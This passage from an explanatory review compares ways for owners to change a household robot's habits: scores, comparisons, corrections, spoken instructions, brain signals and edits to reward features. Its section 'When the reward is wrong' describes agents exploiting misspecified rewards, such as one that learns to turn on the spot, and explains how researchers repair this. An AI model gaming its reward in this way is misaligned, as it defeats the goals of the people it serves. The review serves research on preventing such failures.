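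*Large Reward Models* (2026) trained a vision-language model to score single camera frames, with no hand-written reward for the task. In simulation, policies improved through trial and error using these scores. On two kinds of real robot, the scores determined how much weight to give each part of the recorded behaviour that the robot imitated, and this beat plain imitation on all four tasks. A general model like this can probably recognise whether a mug is upright, but somebody still has to specify which shelf a particular owner prefers.

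### Three hundred scores, three thousand episodes

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, replaced comparisons with a score from 0 to 10 for each whole episode. The program can compare every scored episode with every other, so 300 scores produce 44,850 pairs. But much of the information in these pairs is redundant, because they all come from the same 300 scores. A whole-number score on this scale carries at most 3.5 bits, so 300 scores carry at most about 1,040 bits.

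Because people score inconsistently, the program treats a preference as less certain when the two scores are close. Scores of 8 and 3 become a 99% preference for the first episode, and scores of 8 and 7.5 become 92%. In simulated tests with a scripted teacher, moderate random errors in the scores reduced performance only slightly.

With the same kind of teacher, simulated robots trained on scored episodes learned to walk or handle objects at least as well as those trained with PEBBLE, which received more than three times as many judgements. The saving in viewing time is smaller, because a PEBBLE comparison showed two 50-step clips, while a score usually covered a 300-step episode. Three comparisons therefore took about as long to watch as one scored episode.

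Liu and colleagues also tried the method with real people, either two or four (the paper gives both numbers). About 300 scores were enough to teach a simulated arm to press a button. The interface helped each person score consistently by showing four earlier episodes with their scores. People could also revise those scores or skip an episode.

The standard training run for such tasks lasted 3,000 episodes, or roughly ten for every human score. At one mug a day, that would take more than eight years. These arms began with no skills, so a robot that can already shelve mugs should need far fewer episodes. But training took more episodes with the learned reward than with the true one, because the program had to learn the reward as well as the task.

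In another test, two scripted teachers scored a simulated arm on how it pressed a button. One gave higher scores for using the tip of the gripper, and the other for using the side. In each case, the arm learned the style that scored higher. This is close to the mug owner's request, since both ways complete the task and the choice between them is only a matter of preference.

### When the reward is wrong

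A reward model can match every answer the owner has given and still be wrong about behaviour the owner hasn't seen. Fifty comparisons that favour the lower shelf over the upper one fit the rule "the lower shelf is right", but they also fit "the lower the better". A model that has learned the second rule gives its highest score to a mug on the floor. The longer the robot practises against that model, the more likely it is to learn to put mugs there. One comparison between the floor and the lower shelf could expose the mistake, so the owner has to keep judging new behaviour as the policy changes.

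*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) shows this kind of failure with a hand-written reward. An agent in a small grid earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for every step forward, but lost nothing for turning. If the goal was several squares away, the agent would lose more points walking there than it would earn by reaching it, so it learned to turn on the spot.

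Their method, ITERS, repairs such a reward during training. After each round, the user sees the agent's ten highest-scoring episodes, marks a stretch of bad behaviour and gives a reason. If the mug robot had started putting mugs on the floor, its owner could mark the final movement and give the mug's height as the reason. The program makes 10,000 copies of the marked stretch, keeping the details the user gave as the reason and randomising the rest. A neural network learns from these copies to recognise similar behaviour, and the program penalises that behaviour more heavily each time the user marks it again.

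Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS with a simulated user and no robot. Besides the grid, they used a driving simulator, where the user disliked frequent lane changes, and a stock-keeping task, where the user disliked frequent orders.

| Task | Average number of marks | Rounds | Episodes shown, at 10 per round | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 3 | 50 | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| Stock-keeping | 4.34 | 30 | 300 | 300,000 |
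| Motorway driving | 123.33 | 50 | 500 | 500,000 |

In two of the three tasks, ITERS came to match an agent trained on the correct reward. In the driving task, it came to match that agent's rate of lane changes. Three marks is very few, but a person might have to watch 500 episodes to find three stretches to mark. These averages also come from the best of several penalty strengths. In the grid world, ITERS failed to match the correctly trained agent within 50 rounds with two weaker penalties, and took longer with a stronger one. An owner can't repeat a million steps of training to find the right strength.

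Most of the reduction in human judgements comes from the reason the user gives, which lets the program turn one mark into thousands of examples. This would be harder for a robot that learns from camera images. To randomise everything except the mug's height, the program would have to generate believable pictures of many kitchens, whereas in the grid world it only had to change a few numbers.

A pretrained reward model needs similar repairs when its general training doesn't suit a particular robot. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) presents ARHI, which leaves the main part of such a model unchanged and trains a small addition while the robot works. When an operator briefly intervenes, ARHI uses the intervention to adjust its rewards throughout the task. In six real-robot tasks with human feedback, ARHI reduced human effort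 by 28.0% compared with strong alternatives. Performance also fell 47.6% less when conditions changed after training, so a loss of 20 percentage points, for example, would shrink to about 10.5.

### Asking at the right moment

A robot can also save its owner work by asking only when it needs help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) describes SPARQ, a method that monitors progress during training. The robot asks for feedback when its performance gets noticeably worse or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, then has to wait before asking again. SPARQ also limits the total number of questions.

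In a simulation where an arm picked up a cube, SPARQ used 13.2% of that budget, and constant asking used 26.6%. Both reached a success rate of 100%, compared with 61% for an arm that never asked. But asking at random times also reached 100% and used only 12.6% of the budget. So the experiment shows that constant asking was wasteful, but it doesn't show that SPARQ chose better moments to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H think the task was too simple to reveal a difference between SPARQ and random asking, and say that SPARQ spread its questions more evenly.

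The "person" in this experiment was a program that supplied the right action whenever the arm asked, so it gave corrections rather than scores. The arm also had a programmed measure of its distance from the cube, which let SPARQ detect a lack of progress. A mug robot that followed its habit 99% of the time would appear to make no progress for months, even if it had a similar measure of its owner's taste, so it would ask for help as often as its rules allowed.

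How often a robot should ask for feedback also depends on how much it has already learned. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms with two to seven joints to reach for targets. A simulated teacher checked a fixed proportion of movements, from 0% to 99%. If a checked movement took the hand further from the target, the robot undid it and tried another.

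Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether more feedback is always better, a moderate amount is best, or too much delays learning. Harnack and colleagues reproduced several of these results by changing the difficulty of the task. They found no single best feedback frequency and concluded that it should change as the robot improves. A maker who programs a robot to ask for feedback after every third mug has therefore probably chosen the wrong frequency for at least part of the training. The simulated robots could undo any bad movement, but a real robot can't reverse some mistakes, such as breaking a glass.

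The form of the question matters too. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes an agent that can ask a person for approval, a ranking, a correction, a demonstration or their gaze direction. The agent groups similar situations and asks more questions about groups where recent answers differed from its predictions. It then chooses a format based on how well its model matches the answers so far, how much effort the format takes and how likely the person is to respond, with a bonus for formats it has seldom tried.

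Anand and Saisubramanian tested their method in four simulated settings, including one where a robot had to avoid breaking vases. Agents using the method caused about as much damage as those using the alternatives, or less. When the agent could use only one feedback format, corrections prevented damage with less feedback than other formats, while approvals needed many more examples. Simulated users supplied the feedback in three of the settings, and in the fourth, an Atari game, it came from recordings of people playing. They assume that every answer the agent receives is "immediate and accurate", and leave tests with users to later work.

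A robot can go further and explain what it doesn't know. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table with a laptop on it. If the cup stays upright in every demonstration but passes the laptop at very different distances, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot tells the person that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

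With simulated users and a simulated arm, this approach generally recovered the right reward with fewer extra demonstrations than random questions did. The result was less clear when Merker and colleagues had 12 people guide a real arm by hand. The learned reward's performance improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale after an explanation, but fell by 0.018 when the robot asked without giving a reason and by 0.016 when it first showed what it would do.

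The improvement also depended on the program giving extra weight to the feature it had named. Without this weighting, performance fell by 0.017 even after an explanation. Participants found the work about equally demanding in all three conditions, and only five of the 12 preferred the explanation. The robot in this test always named the right feature, which a real one wouldn't always do.

### Reading the owner's reactions

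An owner who has stopped pressing buttons may still notice mistakes, and brain recordings can pick up some of these reactions. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used error-related potentials, the same signals as in the gesture experiment described earlier. A program estimates the probability *p* that the person has noticed an error and gives the robot a reward of 1 − *p*.

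The brain signals came from recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot. The program played them back during 150 episodes of training a simulated arm to move a can around obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signals, 54% with a detailed hand-written reward, and none with a simple reward for success and penalty for collisions. The brain signals made a large difference, but they supplemented a programmed reward for success, which the mug robot lacks.

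In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used infrared light to measure slower changes in blood flow in the brain. They had recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated arm. Adding the decoded signal to the reward made little or no difference, but the arm learned faster when the program added the signal directly to its value estimates.

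That benefit disappeared if the recordings entered training after the arm's success rate had passed about 20%, so the method may not help a robot that already works. The program had also learned to recognise brain activity that accompanied technically good movements, whatever the participants thought of them. A program trained this way might reward a robot for placing a mug smoothly on the upper shelf, even if the owner disliked it every time.

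### Why simulated users flatter these methods

A simulated user is usually a program that calculates its feedback from a reward the researchers already know. It applies a consistent rule, and it can rate 500 episodes without anyone having to watch them. Harnack and colleagues note that real feedback varies in accuracy, availability and delay, and that people are biased and can change their standards during training. They still defend using simulated users, because so much variation makes it hard to tell what effect a change in the algorithm has had. Simulation is therefore reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it is a poor guide to how much work an owner will have to do.

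A rough calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose a reward model needs 50 comparisons from a perfect simulated user, each carrying one bit. With the 14% error rate estimated earlier from repeated ratings, a real answer carries about 0.42 bits, so the model needs about 120 answers. If the owner ignores half the requests, the robot must ask about 240 times. The owner whose interest halves with every session would stop at 80 answers, which is more than the 50 needed in simulation but about 40 short of the number needed in practice.

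The simulated user's wishes also tend to suit the method. In the driving test, the user objected to more than two lane changes in five steps, a rule that the marked stretches could express exactly. The mug owner, by contrast, may want the lower shelf except when guests are coming, and may not realise this until the robot gets it wrong. Feedback about ordinary evenings, however consistent, will not teach the robot that exception.

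ARHI's 28% is the only saving in human effort among these results that was measured with people working with physical robots. If it applied equally to button presses, the mug owner would need to give 367 thumbs-downs instead of 510.

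## Are corrections, instructions or direct edits faster?

Corrections, instructions and direct edits are usually faster, as long as the owner knows what the robot should have done and the robot is able to do it. A thumbs-down for the upper shelf leaves the robot seven other shelves to try, while "the lower shelf" tells it which one to use. But a correction saves time only if the robot's program can use it. The robot can follow the correction the next evening if the program stores it as a rule, but the owner may have to repeat it many times if the program treats it as one more example for a network with billions of parameters.

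The table compares five ways to change the mug robot's behaviour by how soon each takes effect, whether the change lasts, whether it carries over to new situations, and what skill it requires.

| What the owner does | When behaviour changes | Does it last? | Does it carry over? | What the owner must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down | After many episodes | Yes, after training | Hard to predict | Recognise a good result |
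| Picks the robot's next action from a list | At once | If the program stores the choice | Only to situations the program treats as the same | Know the right action |
| Guides or nudges the arm | At once | After retraining | To nearby positions, less well to different objects | Steer the arm |
| Tells the robot what to do | Within seconds, if the robot knows the command | After retraining, or if the program keeps the instruction | As far as the robot understands the words | Use words the robot has learned |
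| Changes what the robot's reward counts | As soon as the robot has planned again | Yes | Wherever the same features apply, wanted or not | Say or show what matters |

### One piece of advice against a habit

In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (Koert, Kircher and colleagues, 2020), 20 people, most of them new to robots, taught a robot arm to finish a cocktail. The arm could already perform seven actions, such as going to the shelf, grasping the lemon juice and pouring. It had to learn an order of actions that would put sugar and lemon juice in a bowl without adding chocolate or pouring anything on the floor.

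Each person taught the robot for ten episodes with each of two touchscreen interfaces. On the advice screen, the robot showed its next action, and the person could veto it or pick another. On the rating screen, the person could veto the action beforehand and rate it good or bad afterwards.

The robot reached 80% of the maximum reward after a median of 5 episodes with the advice screen, 5.5 with the rating screen and 111 without any human input. These medians exclude three participants' runs that never reached that level, one with the advice screen and two with the rating screen.

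Most people used the rating screen as a slow way of giving advice. They vetoed one proposal after another until the robot offered the action they wanted, and then praised it, so the similar medians don't show that ratings work as well as advice. Ten episodes took a median of 28 minutes on the rating screen, compared with 17 on the advice screen. One participant gave bad ratings to correct actions because the robot hadn't proposed them first, and that robot learned poorly. Others rated how the arm gripped an object instead of whether it had chosen the right action.

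The robot learned quickly because of how the program stored people's advice. A table held an entry, initially zero, for each action in each situation. A suggestion added 1 to the matching entry and a veto subtracted 1. If one action had the highest entry in the current situation, the robot proposed it, regardless of what it had learned by trial and error. In a mug robot built this way, a single suggestion to use the lower shelf would override years of practice with the upper one.

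The figure of 111 comes from simulated robots that started with no information about the right order, so it doesn't measure how long an established habit would last. The stored advice applied only to the situation in which the person gave it. The cocktail task had 648 possible situations, which is few enough to list in a table. A robot that works from camera images almost never gets the same image twice, so its program would have to decide which images count as the same situation. One participant complained that a robot taught by advice would only "replicate" and not really learn.

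### Steering the arm

A VLA has no such list of actions, so people usually correct it by taking the controls. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) compared this with rating the robot's behaviour. After five minutes of practice with the controls, twelve people trained a simulated arm on tasks such as closing a microwave and unplugging a charger. The arm started from ten demonstrations and then practised for 100 episodes.

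The researchers' own method, CEILing, lets a teacher do both. The teacher can steer the arm back on course or, if that is too difficult, press a button to mark the behaviour as bad until it improves. The program trains the policy π to imitate the recorded actions by minimising

$$L(s,a) = -q \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

for each action *a* in situation *s*. The weight *q* is 0 for an action marked bad, so the program ignores it, and 1 for an action that the teacher left alone. Corrected actions get a higher weight, equal to the number of uncorrected actions divided by the number of corrected ones. If the teacher steered for 20% of the steps, each of those steps counts four times, and the two kinds of action have equal influence.

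| What the policy learned from | Average success on the four tasks |
|---|---|
| 10 demonstrations | 38% |
| 10 demonstrations, and the robot's own actions that people rated good | 49% |
| 10 demonstrations and corrections | 73% |
| 10 demonstrations, corrections and all uncorrected actions | 85% |
| 10 demonstrations, corrections and uncorrected actions not marked bad (CEILing) | 92% |

Corrections helped far more than ratings, even though sessions with ratings alone lasted slightly longer. The gain from adding ratings to corrections is less certain, because only a few people trained the robot on each task and results on most tasks varied by around ten points between users. The gain does fit participants' reports that the rating button helped when they couldn't steer the arm out of trouble. Less skilled teachers used the button more and benefited more from it.

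The ratings in this experiment only determined which actions the program imitated. The program had no value function, so the experiment doesn't show how a full reinforcement learning method would have performed with the same ratings. Chisari and colleagues also tried two reinforcement learning methods with a reward for success. Neither solved the tasks, but both had to start without the ten demonstrations.

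On a real arm, 100 training episodes with CEILing took between 18 and 41 minutes per task, including the time to put objects back. The teacher steered for at most 16% of the steps during training, and the arm then succeeded in 78% to 98% of test episodes. The researchers didn't test ratings alone on this arm because policies trained that way had been too poor to run safely.

### How exact does a correction have to be?

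An owner who guides the mug to the lower shelf may still put it down in an awkward place. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, show that learning can tolerate this. Suppose that acting on a correction always removes at least a fraction α of the gap between the robot's choice and the best one. Under some further assumptions, the robot's total shortfall over *T* rounds then grows no faster than

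$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,O(\sqrt{T})$$

Corrections that close only half the gap therefore give a bound twice as large as perfect corrections do. The proof assumes that one policy can satisfy nearly all the corrections at once and that every correction is an improvement. The bound grows as √*T*, as does the guarantee by Chatterji and colleagues for learning from a single right-or-wrong label per episode, so this theory alone doesn't explain why corrections are faster.

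Schmittle and colleagues simulated a small car that followed a path through three homes, choosing at each step among 64 short routes. Its teacher could name the best route, choose between the car's route and a random one, or give general advice, such as to avoid doors. The car consistently needed the fewest corrections when the teacher named the best route. The ranking of the other two methods changed from home to home.

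The teachers were programs that could identify the best of 64 routes, which a person watching a robot might not be able to do. They also stopped correcting the car once its choices met a fixed threshold. In two of the three homes, that threshold was too lenient, so the car stopped improving while its behaviour was still well short of the target. A person who lets small mistakes pass would have the same problem.

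People can also give a direction without naming the right action. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a network φ to predict comments such as "more to the left". Before the robot moves, the program applies the predicted comments to its planned action again and again:

$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s, a_k)$$

If the network outputs corrections of 2 centimetres to the left, then 1 centimetre and then zero, the robot moves 3 centimetres further left than it had planned. The person doesn't need to repeat their comments, because the network has learned to make these corrections.

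Schiavi and colleagues used such comments to guide reinforcement learning in simulated billiards and in navigation with a four-legged robot. To get the same benefit from good-or-bad scores, they needed about five times as many labels in billiards and almost ten times as many in navigation. The difference in billiards could be because each score carries less information than a comment. A shot was scored as good only if it was within 5 degrees of the right direction, which a random shot achieves once in 36 tries, so a score carries about 0.18 bits, while "clockwise" or "anticlockwise" carries about 1 bit. In navigation the margin was 20 degrees, and the same calculation predicts that scores would need only twice as many labels.

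One of their tests resembles the mug owner's request. The four-legged robot passed obstacles on the left and on the right about equally often, and either side worked for the task. After about 500 comments favouring one side, it used that side in 96% of cases and reached its goal as often as before. A program made those comments, but in a separate experiment the researchers gave 500 themselves in less than 40 minutes, using three buttons. That is still a lot for the mug owner, and close to the 510 thumbs-downs under the simple rule, but an owner could give several comments during a single episode.

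### Ten nudges for each mistake

In *FlowCorrect*, Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer corrections on a real robot arm, but they corrected only specific mistakes. They trained a policy on eight demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as pouring from a cup and turning a cup upright, then found starting positions from which the arm usually failed. To correct the arm, a person held a virtual-reality controller and pressed a button to add a small movement to what the arm was already doing. The added movement faded after the person let go.

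A nudge could rescue the current episode at once. To make the change last, the program trained a small addition to the policy on ten corrected episodes for each failure and five ordinary successes, which took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The original network was unchanged, and a second small network, the gate, controlled when the addition was switched on.

| Policy | Success from the corrected starting positions | Success across 30 ordinary positions per task |
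|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 160 trials | 50% |
| Small addition with gate | 134 of 160 trials | 65% |
| Whole network retrained on the same data | 147 of 160 trials | 58% |

Retraining the whole network fixed more of the chosen failures, but the small addition improved results more elsewhere. When the researchers retrained the whole network without the five ordinary successes, its success rate across the ordinary positions fell to 37%, worse than before any correction. Corrections therefore also carry the risk that an update aimed at mugs makes the robot worse at handling glasses. To reduce that risk, a maker would need to include data from some evenings when nothing went wrong.

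Corrections can also interfere with one another. In one task, two corrected positions were close together but needed nudges in different directions. The arm applied one position's correction at both, and succeeded in only three of ten trials at the other. The arm with the small addition also adapted poorly to a smaller cup. After ten corrected episodes with that cup, it poured successfully in two of ten trials, while the fully retrained network succeeded in all ten.

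Both CueLearner and FlowCorrect work best when the robot is almost right. When Schiavi and colleagues moved their simulated robot to a building very unlike its training environment, the comments didn't help. When the comments were allowed to change actions more, success fell from 68% to 61%. As with ResFiT, small adjustments may not be enough to correct the mug robot, because it has the wrong goal.

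### Why telling the robot may not work

The mug owner has already tried the obvious way to change a robot's goal, which is to tell the robot what to do instead. Whether a robot can use a spoken correction depends on what it learned beforehand.

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) splits a robot's control between two policies. Every four seconds, a high-level policy uses camera images to choose a short verbal command, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns this command into movements of the robot's two arms. If a person says "move to the left", the instruction replaces the high-level policy's command, and the low-level policy carries it out as it would any other. The robot's behaviour changes within seconds, without further training.

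A spoken correction alone wouldn't stop the robot from making the same mistake the next day, so the system saves each correction with the camera images from that moment and the two seconds before it. The researchers later train the high-level policy on these recordings, so that it learns to issue the command a person would have given. The low-level policy doesn't change. An owner could therefore get the immediate improvement without the lasting one.

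The researchers tested the system on packing a bag, making trail mix and cleaning a plate. Spoken help raised success by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and the stage the robot had to complete. After two or three rounds of retraining, the robot kept most of this benefit when working alone, with gains of 15 to 45 points.

Retraining for the bag used about 2,000 stretches of behaviour labelled with 120 different spoken commands, each used 17 times on average. If correcting a single habit also took about 17 repetitions, the mug owner would have to say "the lower shelf" every evening for two or three weeks. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers didn't measure how many repetitions a single correction needs.

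Even with a person directing it, the robot packed all three items in no more than half of its attempts. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the low-level policy, which couldn't always do what the person asked. Commands help only if the robot can already carry them out, and this policy had learned its commands from 1,170 demonstrations of the bag task, which operators narrated as they steered the robot.

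*RoboThink*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), shows that corrections can make a robot perform worse when it has never learned to use them. In simulation, the researchers added a small unknown error to every movement command and changed the error from episode to episode. The policy alone succeeded in 42% of episodes. A general-purpose AI model watched the robot, estimated the error and wrote advice such as "push right, slightly". When the researchers appended this kind of advice to the policy's usual instruction, success fell to 16%. The policy had learned to follow instructions that described tasks, but the advice described small adjustments to its movements.

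Zhang and colleagues then trained the policy to read such advice. They gave it examples that had the same camera image but different advice, each with a different correct movement. The policy couldn't predict the movement from the image alone, so it had to use the advice. Success rose to 84%. The training took 840 episodes, but afterwards the policy could respond to advice about errors it hadn't seen, without further training.

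The advice came from an AI model and followed a fixed template. An owner who says "no, further over, like yesterday" would need a similar model to translate that into the template. The experiment still suggests a plausible reason why the mug robot doesn't respond to spoken corrections. Its policy may respond to "put the mug away" but have no training on sentences that modify how or where it does so.

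RoboThink corrects a wrong goal with another method, which needs no training. If the robot is fetching the butter and the user says "the milk, not the butter", the AI model rewrites the task instruction. But when a policy received the corrected task after starting on the wrong one, it completed it in only 7% of episodes, because its training hadn't covered half-finished tasks. The robot therefore first retraces its movements with the gripper open, then starts the corrected task. With this step, it completed 91% to 100% of misheard or changed requests. A household version would have to put down whatever it was holding before opening its gripper.

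A new instruction does not change RoboThink's policy, so the improvement lasts only as long as the program keeps the instruction. This could be an advantage for the mug owner. A stored sentence such as "mugs go on the lower shelf" takes effect at once, and the owner can read, change or delete it, which no one can do with a preference spread over billions of parameters.

### Changing what the reward counts

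Some robots choose their behaviour by planning. They predict the outcome of each option, score it with a reward and carry out the best one. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features. To change the robot's behaviour, the owner only has to change the features or their weights.

Suppose the mug robot can score a shelf by how much free space it has and how low it is, but at first only free space counts.

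| Shelf | Free space | Lowness | Score with weights 1 and 0 | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Lower | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The robot puts a mug on the upper shelf and the owner moves it to the lower one. A rule that Schmittle and colleagues take from earlier work adds the features of the preferred option to the weights and subtracts those of the option the robot chose:

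$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(\text{preferred}) - \phi(\text{chosen})$$

The weight for free space changes by 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the weight for lowness by 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. These changes, from one moved mug, are enough to switch the robot's choice to the lower shelf.

Two systems from 2026 build on this approach. FLEX uses language to change the features of a reward and then plans again, and FERRET learns from edits that a person makes to the scene. Both still use a reward, so using a reward can't by itself be what makes retraining slow. They are fast because they consider only a small set of explanations for what the person wants, and because a planner works out the new behaviour without trial and error. In the example, the program adjusts two numbers and compares two shelves before the arm moves.

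Changing the reward saves much less time if the robot then has to find the new behaviour by trial and error. In simulations of the cocktail task, Koert and colleagues added a reward for each correct ingredient in the bowl. The robot learned faster with this reward but still had to explore.

The example also shows that a correction can be ambiguous. The owner moved one mug and said nothing about space, but the robot now gives free space less weight and may start to crowd its shelves. If it applies the same weights to glasses, it may move those to the lower shelf too. The owner might have meant all mugs, everything fragile, or only this mug because the upper shelf was needed for guests. Saying "mugs should go lower" would rule out some of these readings. But the robot can learn that rule only if its features distinguish mugs from glasses, and the maker has to provide those features or give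 the robot a way to add them.

Planning also requires a usable model of the kitchen, because a robot must predict whether a mug will fit on a shelf before it can compare shelves. Most of the VLAs in the earlier sections go straight from camera images to movements and have no separate reward that an owner could edit.

### When a reward is the better tool

All these alternatives depend on the teacher knowing more than the robot about what to do. Koert and colleagues tested what happens when the teacher doesn't. In a second task, the same 20 people helped the arm sort objects into two boxes. The right box depended on weight, which the robot could feel but the people couldn't see. The objects also had two colours, which were irrelevant. People could still help with the order of actions, such as picking an object up before going to a box, but they could only guess which box was right.

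The researchers programmed the robot to rely more on its own experience after seven episodes and to question advice that contradicted that experience. All the robots then learned to sort perfectly within 20 episodes. The median was 12 episodes with the advice screen and 11 with the rating screen, compared with 16.5 without people. Human input therefore reduced the number of episodes by about a third or less, compared with about 95% in the cocktail task. In simulation, random advice about the box harmed learning if the robot never questioned it.

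Not all participants welcomed being questioned. Only eight of the 20 accepted all the robot's suggestions, and six rejected more than 60%. Several wanted to know the robot's reasons. With the advice screen, a person who insisted on the wrong box could still make the robot use it, even after it had learned the right one.

A reward based on the outcome doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't specify a method, so the robot can discover one its teacher doesn't know. A robot that only imitates can't improve on its teacher's actions in this way, although it can become more consistent than the teacher by copying only the best of them. In the billiards experiments by Schiavi and colleagues, the robot adapted to changes in the table about ten times faster with directional comments, but only continued training on rewards eventually recovered all the lost performance.

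Rewards are also useful when people can recognise a good result but can't produce it. An owner may want a robot to close the cupboard door more quietly without knowing which joint should slow down, or when. Telling the robot to be quieter would help only if it had already learned how to move more quietly. Closing a door gently by remote control is hard, and a clumsy correction could teach the robot to slam it. The owner needs no skill to rate the sound, and a microphone could rate it instead.

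The two requests therefore need different tools. The owner can name the right shelf for the mugs, and a stored instruction could change the robot's choice that evening. To learn to close the door quietly, the robot could start from its present movement and practise with a reward for doing so, while the owner steps in if the door starts to slam. HIL-SERL and its successors combine rewards and interventions in this way. After the cocktail task, Koert and colleagues asked their participants which screen they would use in future, and 30% wanted both.
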